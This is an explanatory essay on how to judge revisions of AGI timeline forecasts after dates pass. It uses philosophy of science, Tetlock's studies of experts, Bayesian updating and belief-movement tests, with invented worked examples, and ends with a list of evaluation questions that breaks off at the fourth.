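# Revising AGI timelines after missed dates: when it is updating and when it is moving the goalposts

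## Background: forecasts of AGI's date and the charge of moving the goalposts

When a forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) passes or starts to look too early, the forecaster usually names a later one, and critics call the change an evasion. Sceptics often propose a harder test after an AI system passes one they had put forward, and critics accuse them of evasion too.

AGI means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though forecasters often mean different things by it. Their forecasts of when it will arrive are called timelines. Governments and companies plan around them, so it matters whether forecasters changed a date because of new evidence or because they didn't want to be wrong.

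Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success or failure once the result is known or in sight, so that nobody ever scores the original claim. Changing a forecast because of new evidence is different. A weather forecaster does her job properly if on Monday she gives Saturday a 70% chance of rain, and on Thursday lowers it to 20% because the front has turned north. Monday's forecast stays on record, so anyone can check how often her 70% forecasts come true. Revised AGI dates are harder to judge because AGI can arrive only once, which leaves no earlier arrivals to check forecasts against.

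### What a forecast of AGI's date contains

A checkable forecast names a milestone, assigns probabilities to its possible arrival dates, and states any conditions.

The date a forecaster gives for AGI depends heavily on which milestone they have in mind. AI that could take over any job people do at a computer might come years before AI that could also rewire a house, so two forecasters who agree completely about the technology can give dates ten years apart. Forecasting websites address this with resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as answered. People who forecast in essays or interviews often don't state such conditions, and anyone trying to judge their forecasts then ends up arguing about what they meant.

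Conditions are assumptions that a forecaster makes without trying to forecast them, such as that there will be no war over Taiwan or no law that halts the training of large models. If a condition fails, the forecast no longer applies and nobody can score it as right or wrong. This is fair if the original forecast stated the condition, but much less fair if the forecaster first mentions it after the forecast has missed.

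Summaries most often go wrong over the probabilities. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives these chances for the arrival of AGI:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% |
| 2030 | 8% | 36% |
| 2031 | 7% | 43% |
| 2032 | 6% | 49% |
| 2033 | 5% | 54% |
| 2034–2043 | 20% (2% a year) | 74% |
| 2044–2063 | 16% (0.8% a year) | 90% |
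| After 2063, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her modal year, the single year she thinks most likely, is 2028. Her median date, by which she gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, falls in 2033. The mean is the average of the years, each weighted by its probability, so it depends on how she treats the last row. If she leaves that row out and averages over arrivals up to 2063, the mean is about 2036. If she assumes that the last 10% arrives in 2100 on average, the mean is 2042. If she allows any chance that AGI never comes, the mean has no finite value. The median does not depend on how far out the tail runs, which is a good reason to prefer it.

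Her probability for each year rises quickly and then falls over decades, so more than half of the total lies after the peak. A newspaper could report 2028, 2033 or 2036 as the year in which she "predicts AGI". A reporter who quotes her mode (2028) in one article and her median (2033) in the next will announce a five-year delay even though her forecast hasn't changed. Surveys limited to futures in which AGI arrives also produce earlier medians than surveys that allow "never" as an answer.

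Unlike a forecast, a scenario describes one possible path in detail, so it has to place AGI in a particular year. AI 2027, a story of the near future published in April 2025, is an example. If the forecaster in the table set a scenario in 2028, her most likely year for AGI, she would still put an 88% chance on AGI arriving in another year or not at all. The whole scenario would be even less likely than AGI arriving in 2028, because its other events would have to happen too.

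Readers tend to find a more detailed forecast more believable, even though adding detail can't make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than other forecasters gave to a break for any reason, which includes a break after an invasion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect when he asked experts whether Quebec would leave Canada. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins's blog review of Tetlock's book, the experts' probabilities for the plain question added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock split the question into scenarios involving election results, referendums and recessions, the sum rose to 1.58 on average.

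Readers may mistake a vivid story about a given year for a prediction that its author never made, and feel cheated when the year passes. Authors can prevent this by printing their median forecast next to the story. A disclaimer added only after the year has passed is much less useful.

A date can also pass without the forecaster having made a mistake. If 2028 ends without AGI, the outcome will be one to which the forecaster in the table gave an 82% chance. Someone who gave a 90% chance of AGI by then would have to explain the miss, and someone who announced "AGI by 2028" would be wrong. Even when a forecaster's median date passes without AGI, that is weak evidence against the forecaster, because good forecasters should see about half of their medians pass before the event.

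Revising a forecast before its date is different from revising it after a miss. Suppose that in 2027 a forecaster moves her median from 2033 to 2036. She has no failure to excuse, so the question is whether her evidence warrants a change of that size. In principle, one can check this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities. But a forecaster can abuse early revision by pushing the date back every year before it arrives, so that she never has to account for a missed one. The remedy is to keep every dated version of the forecast and score each one.

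### Ad hoc rescue: Popper, Duhem and Lakatos

Philosophers of science worked on the same problem before there was a field of AI. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he noted that a stubborn defender can always get around such an observation by redefining a term, adding an ad hoc assumption, or casting doubt on the experimenter. Logic does not forbid these moves, so Popper proposed a methodological rule against them, which scientists accept beforehand if they want their theories to be testable.

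Popper allowed exceptions to the ban. He accepted an extra assumption if it made the theory easier to test, and a change of definition if scientists then treated the result as a new theory and tested it afresh.

Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2023 that AI able to do any remote office job would exist by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he might change the definition and announce that AGI has arrived, since chatbots can now talk about any subject. Or he might say that some laboratory has built it and is keeping it secret, which makes his forecast harder to test because nobody outside can check. A sceptic can make the same moves. Suppose she wrote that no program could translate a novel well without understanding it. When a program translates one well, she says that translation never required understanding, a shift that AI researchers call the "AI effect". Popper's allowance for new definitions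 lets him adopt the looser meaning of AGI and her the stricter test of understanding, once they have put on record that their old claims failed.

The rule is hard to apply because, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906, nobody tests a physical theory alone. A prediction follows from the theory together with many other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the starting conditions. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis. If a theory T and assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ jointly imply a prediction P, and P turns out false, then at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. We can't infer from this alone which one, so T may still be true.

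When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained Mercury's deviation the same way and named the unseen planet Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's theory.

The best-known example in AI is a forecast about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks. He said in 2016 that it was time to stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Five years later hospitals were still hiring them. His advice depended on four assumptions: that neural networks would come to read scans as well as specialists do, that reading scans was most of the job, that hospitals and regulators would accept the software, and that demand for scans would not outgrow the time saved. Hinton told *The New York Times*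 in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right on both counts, but the fact that radiologists still have work doesn't settle it. That requires checking each assumption separately, for instance by giving programs and specialists the same scans.

In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of revisions over time. This was a middle position between a strict reading of Popper, which would require a forecaster to drop a whole theory at the first miss, and a generous reading of Duhem, which would let the forecaster keep it forever. Lakatos thought it normal and often wise for scientists in a "research programme" to keep a hard core of ideas and adjust a "protective belt" of lesser assumptions when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to predictions of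 new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only account for facts that were already known.

Alexis Clairaut's revision of the date for the return of Halley's Comet was progressive in this sense. Edmond Halley had predicted that the comet would return around the end of 1758. Clairaut and two helpers calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. In November 1758, before anyone had sighted the comet, he announced that it would pass closest to the Sun in about the middle of April 1759, with an error of perhaps a month. It did so on 13 March. Clairaut had moved the date later, but he gave a reason that other astronomers could check, and he announced the new date early enough that observations could prove it wrong.

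AI researchers made a progressive revision to the rule for allocating computing power when training language models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into a larger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, concluding that the model and the amount of training text should grow in step. They kept the hard core, the idea that performance improves predictably with scale, and drew a new prediction from the change: a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's Gopher should outperform it if trained with the same computing power on more than four times as much text. The smaller model they built, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher on nearly every test.

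As an example of a degenerating series, imagine a forecaster who in 2022 expects AGI in 2025, in 2025 expects it in 2028, and explains each time that progress has been a little slower than he hoped. Nothing that happens before 2028 could count against him. He could fix this and keep the 2028 date by giving an explanation for the delay that can be tested sooner. He might say that current systems lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, that no system will therefore finish a month-long software project before the end of 2026, and that one will do so during 2027. Either prediction could then prove wrong before 2028.

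Lakatos set no time limit for a degenerating research programme to recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, the standard gives nobody a reason to quit in any particular year. The objection matters for AI because neural networks spent long periods out of favour before their successes of the 2010s, and anyone judging the programme strictly would have ended it before then.

### What people do when a prediction fails

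Those standards describe how people ought to revise, but the most famous account of what they actually do concerns a flying-saucer group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would collect her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after the saucers failed to come, the believers kept their faith and sought converts, which they had hardly done before. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with the facts and relieve it by finding ways to keep the beliefs. Critics can also use the book to insult any forecaster who names a new date, by comparing the forecaster to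 Martin's group.

The evidence behind the insult is doubtful. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, drew on newly unsealed files from Festinger's papers and found that the group had sought converts for months before the flood was due, through letters to editors, magazine articles and appeals to local schoolchildren. Riecken, whom the members revered as Brother Henry, pressed them that night to admit that the prophecy had failed. He later came back into the house and said his doubts had gone, and Martin then wrote down the message that the group's goodness had averted the flood. In 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her group dissolved. Kelly also points to studies of other religious groups, including the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies reduced recruiting. He suspects that people have the opposite impression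 because groups that survive a failed date are easier to observe than groups that fold.

Kelly even accuses the three psychologists of bending their own theory to fit the evidence. Early in December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideas to a salesman of cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of the quiet period. On 18 December she did much the same with an airman, but the book describes that as a recruiting drive.

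Kelly's evidence about recruiting and how long the belief lasted is stronger than his evidence about excuses for the failed prediction. Charles Laughead, Martin's most active follower, told the same UFO magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had gone up, which is a plain reinterpretation of the prediction. A single case also can't settle whether a theory is right. Ryan Whalen, in a report for The Debrief quoted in the blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), notes that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older work.

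Tetlock's study of experts is much larger, and its subjects were more like the people who forecast AGI. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others, and collected about 28,000 predictions from them, according to an issue of Cato Unbound that he led with Dan Gardner. The project took almost twenty years because he had to wait for the outcomes. A typical question offered three possibilities, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration, which is high if events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time. He also scored them on discrimination, which is high if they give large probabilities to what happens and small ones to what doesn't.

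The experts did barely better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

Tetlock also went back to the experts whose forecasts had failed. In a 1998 paper, he reported that their average confidence in their reading of the situation was 6.3 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.5 to 7.6 for experts whose forecasts had succeeded. A failed forecast had barely reduced their confidence in the thinking behind it. A 1999 paper described the defences they used to explain the failures. The political examples in this table are Tetlock's, except for the last, and the AGI versions are invented.

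| Defence | In politics | About AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never held | Real shock therapy would have stopped the inflation, but no government tried it | The laboratories never got the computing power that the forecast assumed |
| An outside event broke the chain | Privatisation would have brought growth under a sounder monetary policy | A trade war cut off the supply of chips |
| It almost happened | The hardliners' coup in Moscow nearly succeeded | A system passed all but one part of the test |
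| Off on timing | The European Union may still fall apart | AGI is coming, a few years later |
| One miss proves little | Nobody can predict politics reliably | Nobody can predict technology reliably |

Forecasters whose predictions failed often argued that they had nearly been right. Experts who had said in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian pointed to the coup attempt of August 1991. Observers of South Africa who had expected white rule to continue said that it might well have done so without two exceptional men, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. This defence carries weight if there was already a way to measure how close the forecast came before the result was known. For example, a system that scores 79% on a test with a pass mark of 80% has come close by a standard set in advance, whereas a general feeling that chatbots are close to AGI doesn't rest on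 any such standard.

The most natural defense of a missed AGI forecast is that it was "off on timing", since anyone who thinks AGI is possible can nearly always move the date a little later. But a claim that AGI will arrive eventually can't be proven wrong in any given year. To make it testable again, the expert has to give a new date and should explain why the old one was wrong.

Tetlock's book also describes experts who said they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. People who warn of early AGI can make a strong case for this if being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. It is a good argument for acting early, but it does not make the stated probability more accurate. An author who means "prepare as if AGI were coming by 2028" can write that instead.

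Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's distinction to sort his experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand ideas. Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs used the defences most. In the 1999 paper, the heaviest users were experts who had been very confident at the start and experts with a high need for closure, which measures how strongly a person wants a firm answer. The experts who defended themselves hardest tended to keep the same level of confidence, while the others lowered theirs.

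Tetlock also calculated how much each surprised expert should have changed their confidence, given the odds they had stated beforehand. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%, and that in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. At those rates, if the evidence should have lowered an expert's confidence in her own view from 70% to 40%, a fox would drop to about 52% and a hedgehog to about 64%.

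The results apply only partly to AGI. The experts were answering a survey with little at stake, mostly about politics and economics. The hedgehogs' errors cancelled out, so the average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average. Foxes did worst in the Quebec exercise, where their probabilities summed to 2.09 rather than 1.

Tetlock did not treat these defences as proof of bias, because any of them could be true. The Moscow coup might really have succeeded, and some predicted events do arrive late. He became suspicious because, across many people, experts who pleaded a near miss for themselves almost never accepted the same plea from rivals whose predictions had also failed. Some hedgehogs protested that his deadlines were too short for the long trends they had in mind, but they came from opposite ends of politics, and their trends could not all be real. Tetlock also tried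 scoring rules that made allowance for "right mistakes", and the foxes still scored better than the hedgehogs.

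## How a forecast should change when a date passes

Tetlock could work out how far his surprised experts should have moved because they had stated their odds in advance. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, so her odds are 1 to 3. Then an AI system completes a software project that would take a skilled person a month. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so her odds become 3 to 3 and her probability rises to 50%. Suppose instead that an AI company raises a record sum from investors, and she thinks this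 was 90% likely either way. The ratio is then 1, so she should stay at 25%.

### When nothing has happened yet

A year that passes without AGI is also evidence, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 35% later. These add up to 40% by the end of 2027 and 55% by the end of 2028, so her median date falls in 2028.

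If 2027 ends without AGI, she can update her forecast by treating each arrival year as a separate hypothesis. The chances for 2025, 2026 and 2027 drop to zero. The lack of AGI so far fits every later year equally well, so their relative odds don't change, and 2028 is still one and a half times as likely as 2029. The chances for the later years used to add up to 60% and must now add up to 100%, so she divides each by 0.6. The chance for 2028 rises from 15% to 25%, for 2029 from 10% to about 17%, and for everything later from 35% to 58%. That puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at only 42%, so her median is after 2029.

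How far after depends on how she spread the last 35%. If she spread it evenly over 2030 to 2043, at 2.5% a year, her forecast changes like this for as long as AGI fails to arrive:

| Date of the forecast | Chance of AGI in the coming year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10% | 65% | August 2028 |
| January 2026 | 11% | 61% | End of 2028 |
| January 2027 | 25% | 56% | Middle of 2029 |
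| January 2028 | 25% | 42% | End of 2031 |

Her median has moved back by three years and four months in three years, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. A journalist who asked for her median every January would have three delays to report, the last one two and a half years long. The last delay was so long because 2027 had been her most likely year and her remaining probability was spread thinly over the years after 2029.

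The table also shows that her chance of AGI in the coming year went up while her chance of AGI by the end of 2029 went down, which people find hard to accept. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern in someone waiting for a bus that may not be running. As he waits, it becomes more likely both that the bus will come in the next minute and that no bus is coming at all.

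The forecaster in the table assumed that AGI would arrive by 2043. Someone who is unsure whether it will ever arrive also has to update the probability that it will. In a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, one participant started with a 90% chance that people would ever create AI and spread it evenly over the years 2000 to 2100. If AI had not arrived by 2050, the 90% would have dropped only to about 82%. Without AI, it would have fallen to 47% by 2090 and 15% by 2098. He then tried a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. This also gave 82% in 2050, but the figure fell to 17% by 2070, when the even spread would have left about 73%, and to 1% by 2080.

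A missed date should therefore greatly reduce confidence in a forecast only if the forecaster had put a lot of probability before that date. The participant applied this point to critics who mock AI researchers because someone once predicted AI for "19xx", arguing that the date's passing should have lowered the researchers' confidence only a little unless they had been very sure of an early date.

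### A median that stays twenty years away

The hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. In the table it rose from 10% to 25% a year. Suppose another forecaster thinks that AGI depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time, and puts the hazard at a constant 3.5% a year. The chance of twenty years without AGI is then 0.965 to the power of 20, or 0.49, so his median is just under twenty years away. If he makes the forecast in 2026, the median is around 2046. If 2036 arrives without AGI and he keeps the same hazard, it moves to about 2056.

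A forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, can keep saying it is the same number of years away for a century without contradicting himself. Similarly, a radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than one of the same isotope made this morning. So when Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found in *How We're Predicting AI* that predictions of AI 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, that alone did not show that anyone had reasoned badly.

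A forecaster can be consistent and still have the wrong estimate of the yearly chance of AGI. If that chance is 3.5%, the probability of sixty years without AGI is about 12%. If it is 0.5%, the probability is 74%. Sixty years without AGI therefore favour the lower estimate by about 6 to 1, and a forecaster who still holds to 3.5% after that time needs some other reason to do so.

Someone who starts with no idea how likely an event is in any given year should lower their estimate with each year that passes without it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to do this: after N years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next year is 1/(N + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* applies the rule to AGI for someone who knows only that N years have passed without it. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI got its name at the Dartmouth workshop, N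 was 70 in 2026, so the chance of AGI in the following year was about 1.4%. The median arrival date is N + 1 years away, which was 71 years in 2026, and it moves two years later for every year that passes without AGI.

In 1956, when N was zero, Laplace's rule would have given AGI an awkwardly high 50% chance of arriving within a year. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found severe problems with using the rule for AGI and replaced it with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first try. A forecaster might choose 1 in 300 for the first year and otherwise follow Laplace's reasoning. She expects little from any single year, so her forecast falls slowly. Each failure adds one to the 300, and after seventy years without AGI she still gives the next year a 1 in 370 chance.

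These rules use no knowledge about AI systems and cover only how a forecaster should change her estimate as time passes without AGI. Evidence about what the systems can do is separate and has its own likelihood ratios. It can easily outweigh a few years without AGI, in either direction.

### What a miss costs the forecaster

So far the forecasters have been updating their dates. Their audience also has to make a different calculation about how much to trust the forecasters.

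Suppose a forecaster announces every January that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by December, while a rival says 5%. Three years go by without AGI. The forecaster had given this outcome a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the rival about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the evidence favours the rival by about 7 to 1. A listener who began by trusting them equally should now put 87% on the rival's view and 13% on the forecaster's.

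The forecaster may see no reason to change his forecast. His model gives AGI a constant 50% chance of arriving each year, so he can consistently say "50% by December" again in the fourth January. The listener, who averages the two views, now gives his less weight, and her probability of AGI within a year has fallen from 27.5% to 10.7%. An honest forecaster ought to do the same, keeping a few rival models in mind and shifting weight away from his favourite when it does badly.

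After a missed date, how far a forecaster moves her date can differ greatly from how much trust she should lose. The forecaster in the table gave a 60% chance to reaching 2028 without AGI. The evidence favors a rival who gave it 90% by only 1.5 to 1, so a listener who had trusted them equally should still put 40% on her view. Yet her median moved by more than three years, and anyone who judged her by that change would think her record far worse than it is. The change in date can also make a record look better than it is. If a forecaster announced a 90% chance of AGI by 2027 and now says 2028, his date has slipped by only a year, but the evidence favors the same rival over him by 9 to 1.

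The blogger Scott Alexander draws the same distinction for repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient taking an untested drug. His doctor warns him that 100 mg may not be safe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. None of these doses harms him, so he stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had predicted only that one of the doses might kill him, not that any particular dose would.

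Alexander illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. One theory holds that each new type of weapon the West sends carries a 2% risk that Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and another puts the risk at zero. If someone gives the two theories even odds, three new weapons without a nuclear strike should lower his confidence in the first only from 50% to 48.5%. Theories that assign a high probability should lose credibility much faster when the event doesn't happen. In another example, a pundit says there is a 90% chance that the next government will abolish elections. A listener who had thought this practically impossible averages the two views and arrives at 45%. After three terms in which elections continue, his estimate should fall to 0.09%.

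The doctor's excuse depends on the danger increasing over time. Any drug is toxic at some dose, and each dose was larger than the last. Alexander thinks AI is similar, because it would be surprising if AI never became powerful no matter how far it advanced. He does not excuse the pundit this way, because nothing makes a coup more likely at each election than at the one before.

His argument is sound, but it defends only people who gave low probabilities when they issued the warning. After a year passes without AGI, a speaker may be tempted to remember "AGI is coming next year" as "there was some chance that AGI would come next year", and a listener can't check which the speaker meant unless the speaker wrote down a probability beforehand.

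People who keep score can also err in the other direction, by counting one miss several times. The three 50% forecasts above could be multiplied together because each covered a different year. If someone says in ten interviews that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and it doesn't arrive, the ten statements count as one miss because they all cover the same period.

### Which changes a forecaster may expect

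If a forecaster already knows that next year's evidence will on average raise her probability, she should raise it now. The LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the principle this name, and notes that it is also known as the law of total expectation. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

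Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030. She thinks there is a 25% chance that an upcoming model will be able to run a small business unaided, and if it can, she will raise her forecast to 70%. Then she must lower it to 30% if the model can't, because 0.25 × 70% plus 0.75 × 30% is 40%. If she plans to stay at 40% after a failure, the average is 47.5%, and that should be her forecast today.

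She can still predict which way her confidence will probably move. There is a 75% chance that it will soon fall by ten points and a 25% chance that it will rise by thirty. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. This reader can be 99% sure that his confidence will rise, but only by one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will collapse.

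Carlsmith also borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which a person should expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. If you raise your estimate to 50% instead, the missing sign can't justify it.

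The principle limits how far anyone should expect their forecast to move. A probability should have at most a one in two chance of ever doubling, and at most a one in ten chance of ever growing tenfold. A sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance should therefore be at least 90% sure that he will never raise it to 20%. An enthusiast who is 98% sure of AGI by 2030 should likewise be at least 90% sure that he will never fall to 80%, because his doubt would then have grown tenfold, from 2% to 20%.

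Sceptics who wait for a particular sign before raising their forecast can be inconsistent without noticing. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below one in a thousand because no paper in *Nature* has made the case that the risk is real. If there is even a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

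Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own forecast. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that, once such systems existed, he would on average be about 92% confident of avoiding a catastrophe. He expected to be far more frightened than that if he actually faced such systems, so he decided that 5% was too low. He had no new evidence, but he had noticed that his estimates were inconsistent. He recommends that people who notice this say "oops" and change the number, regardless of what they said before.

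A forecaster's published dates can move predictably later, even though she can't expect her probability for a fixed date to change on average. In January 2025 the forecaster in the table gave a 65% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. She gave a 10% chance that it would arrive during 2025, which would raise the 65% to 100%, and a 90% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to 61.1%. The weighted average of these is 65%, the same as her original forecast. But if AGI had arrived in 2025, nobody would have kept asking her for a date, so any later list of her forecasts covers only the cases where it didn't. In those cases her median moves later every January, and she could have predicted this at the start.

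So one way to judge a revised date is to compare it with the date that the old forecast already implied. If in January 2028 she names the end of 2031, she has only adjusted her old forecast for the time that has passed without AGI. If she names 2034, she needs evidence for the extra two or three years. If she keeps August 2028, she has become much more optimistic even though her date hasn't changed, because she now gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within eight months, and her old forecast would have given it about 17%.

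Outside AI, forecasters tend to keep revising in the same direction more than they should. The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, pointed out that if a forecast already contains everything the forecaster knows, the direction of one revision should not predict the direction of the next. He checked forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in fifty of fifty-one tests, revisions tended to follow earlier ones in the same direction. The forecasters seem to have absorbed news gradually. AGI dates that keep moving the same way may have the same cause, but one has to subtract the shift due to waiting before faulting anyone.

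### How much changing of mind is too much

A forecaster can also err by swinging back and forth. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for this that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast would have been.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" proves that, for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement in a probability over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. People who keep changing their minds should therefore be learning something and, on average, becoming more certain.

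If a probability goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). By conservation of expected evidence, q equals p on average, so the difference is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone waiting to see whether two coins both land heads. He starts at 25%, so his uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, he drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, he goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16.

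If someone's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 50% to 30% and then to 60%, the movement is 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13. Her uncertainty falls by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The movement is thirteen times the fall in uncertainty, which looks damning. All of the excess comes from the second step, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal for any change that starts at 50%.

A single series of forecasts proves very little, though, because the theorem is about averages. Augenblick and Rabin describe a perfect Bayesian who starts at 50% and receives two signals, each with a 75% chance of being right. In three cases out of eight the signals disagree, and her probability goes to 25% or 75% and then back to 50%. Her movement is then 0.125, although she has learned nothing and made no mistake. To conclude with 95% confidence that a single series isn't Bayesian, when it starts at 50% and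 runs until the answer is known, they at first require a movement of 5. Better proofs lower this to about 2.1, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.3, which is still ten times the movement in the example. For collections of forecasts, they recommend using the test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take more than twenty series like hers.

A single series of forecasts also can't show that someone moved too little. In another of their examples, a politician will win unless he makes a blunder before polling day. Each day without a blunder should raise his chances slightly, so an observer can go from 50% to 100% in steps so small that the total movement is close to zero. Someone whose probability of AGI by 2030 falls slightly each month that nothing happens may be reasoning just as well.

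With enough data, the test can detect forecasts that move too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test, once Augenblick and Rabin had filtered out very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

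The test requires probabilities, but much of the public argument is about dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no series of expected values, however wild, is suspicious on its own, because the judgment depends on how uncertain the person was. Suppose two forecasters both move their average date for AGI from 2032 to 2037, a squared change of 25. The first had a standard deviation of three years, and so a variance of 9, which means her squared changes until AGI arrived should have added up to 9 on average. The second had a standard deviation of fifteen years and a variance of 225, so five years is a small adjustment for him. Reporters who print only the two dates leave out the uncertainty that readers need to tell these forecasters apart.

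### Five questions to ask of any revision

People seldom publish enough numbers for anyone to apply these rules exactly. The questions below cover the same points in a form that works for real cases, and they apply equally to a forecaster who moves a date and a sceptic who changes a test.

1. **Was the earlier probability on record?** Without it nobody can calculate what the miss should cost. "AGI by 2027" could have meant a 90% chance or a 30% chance, and the speaker has every reason to remember the lower one. A sceptic who said that machines would not write good novels "any time soon" has left himself the same room.

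2. **Did the milestone and the conditions stay the same?** If they changed, there are two forecasts, and the old one still needs a score. A forecaster may have good reasons for preferring a new definition, as Popper allowed, but these don't turn a miss into a hit.

3. **Would opposite evidence have moved the forecast the other way?** In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described courts in which a woman's fear proved her guilt and her calm proved it too. An enthusiast reasons like this if he takes every new model as a sign that AGI is near and every long gap between models as a sign that the companies are hiding something. So does a sceptic for whom a failed test shows that the machine can't think and a passed one shows that the test was too easy. The best evidence on this point is a statement, made before the result, of what each outcome would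 mean.

4. **Does the size of the change fit the evidence?** One first takes away the part that comes from waiting, and then asks how much more likely the new evidence was under one view than under the other. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A forecaster who moves her date by two years after an impressive demonstration, and by two months after her most likely year has passed, fits that pattern.

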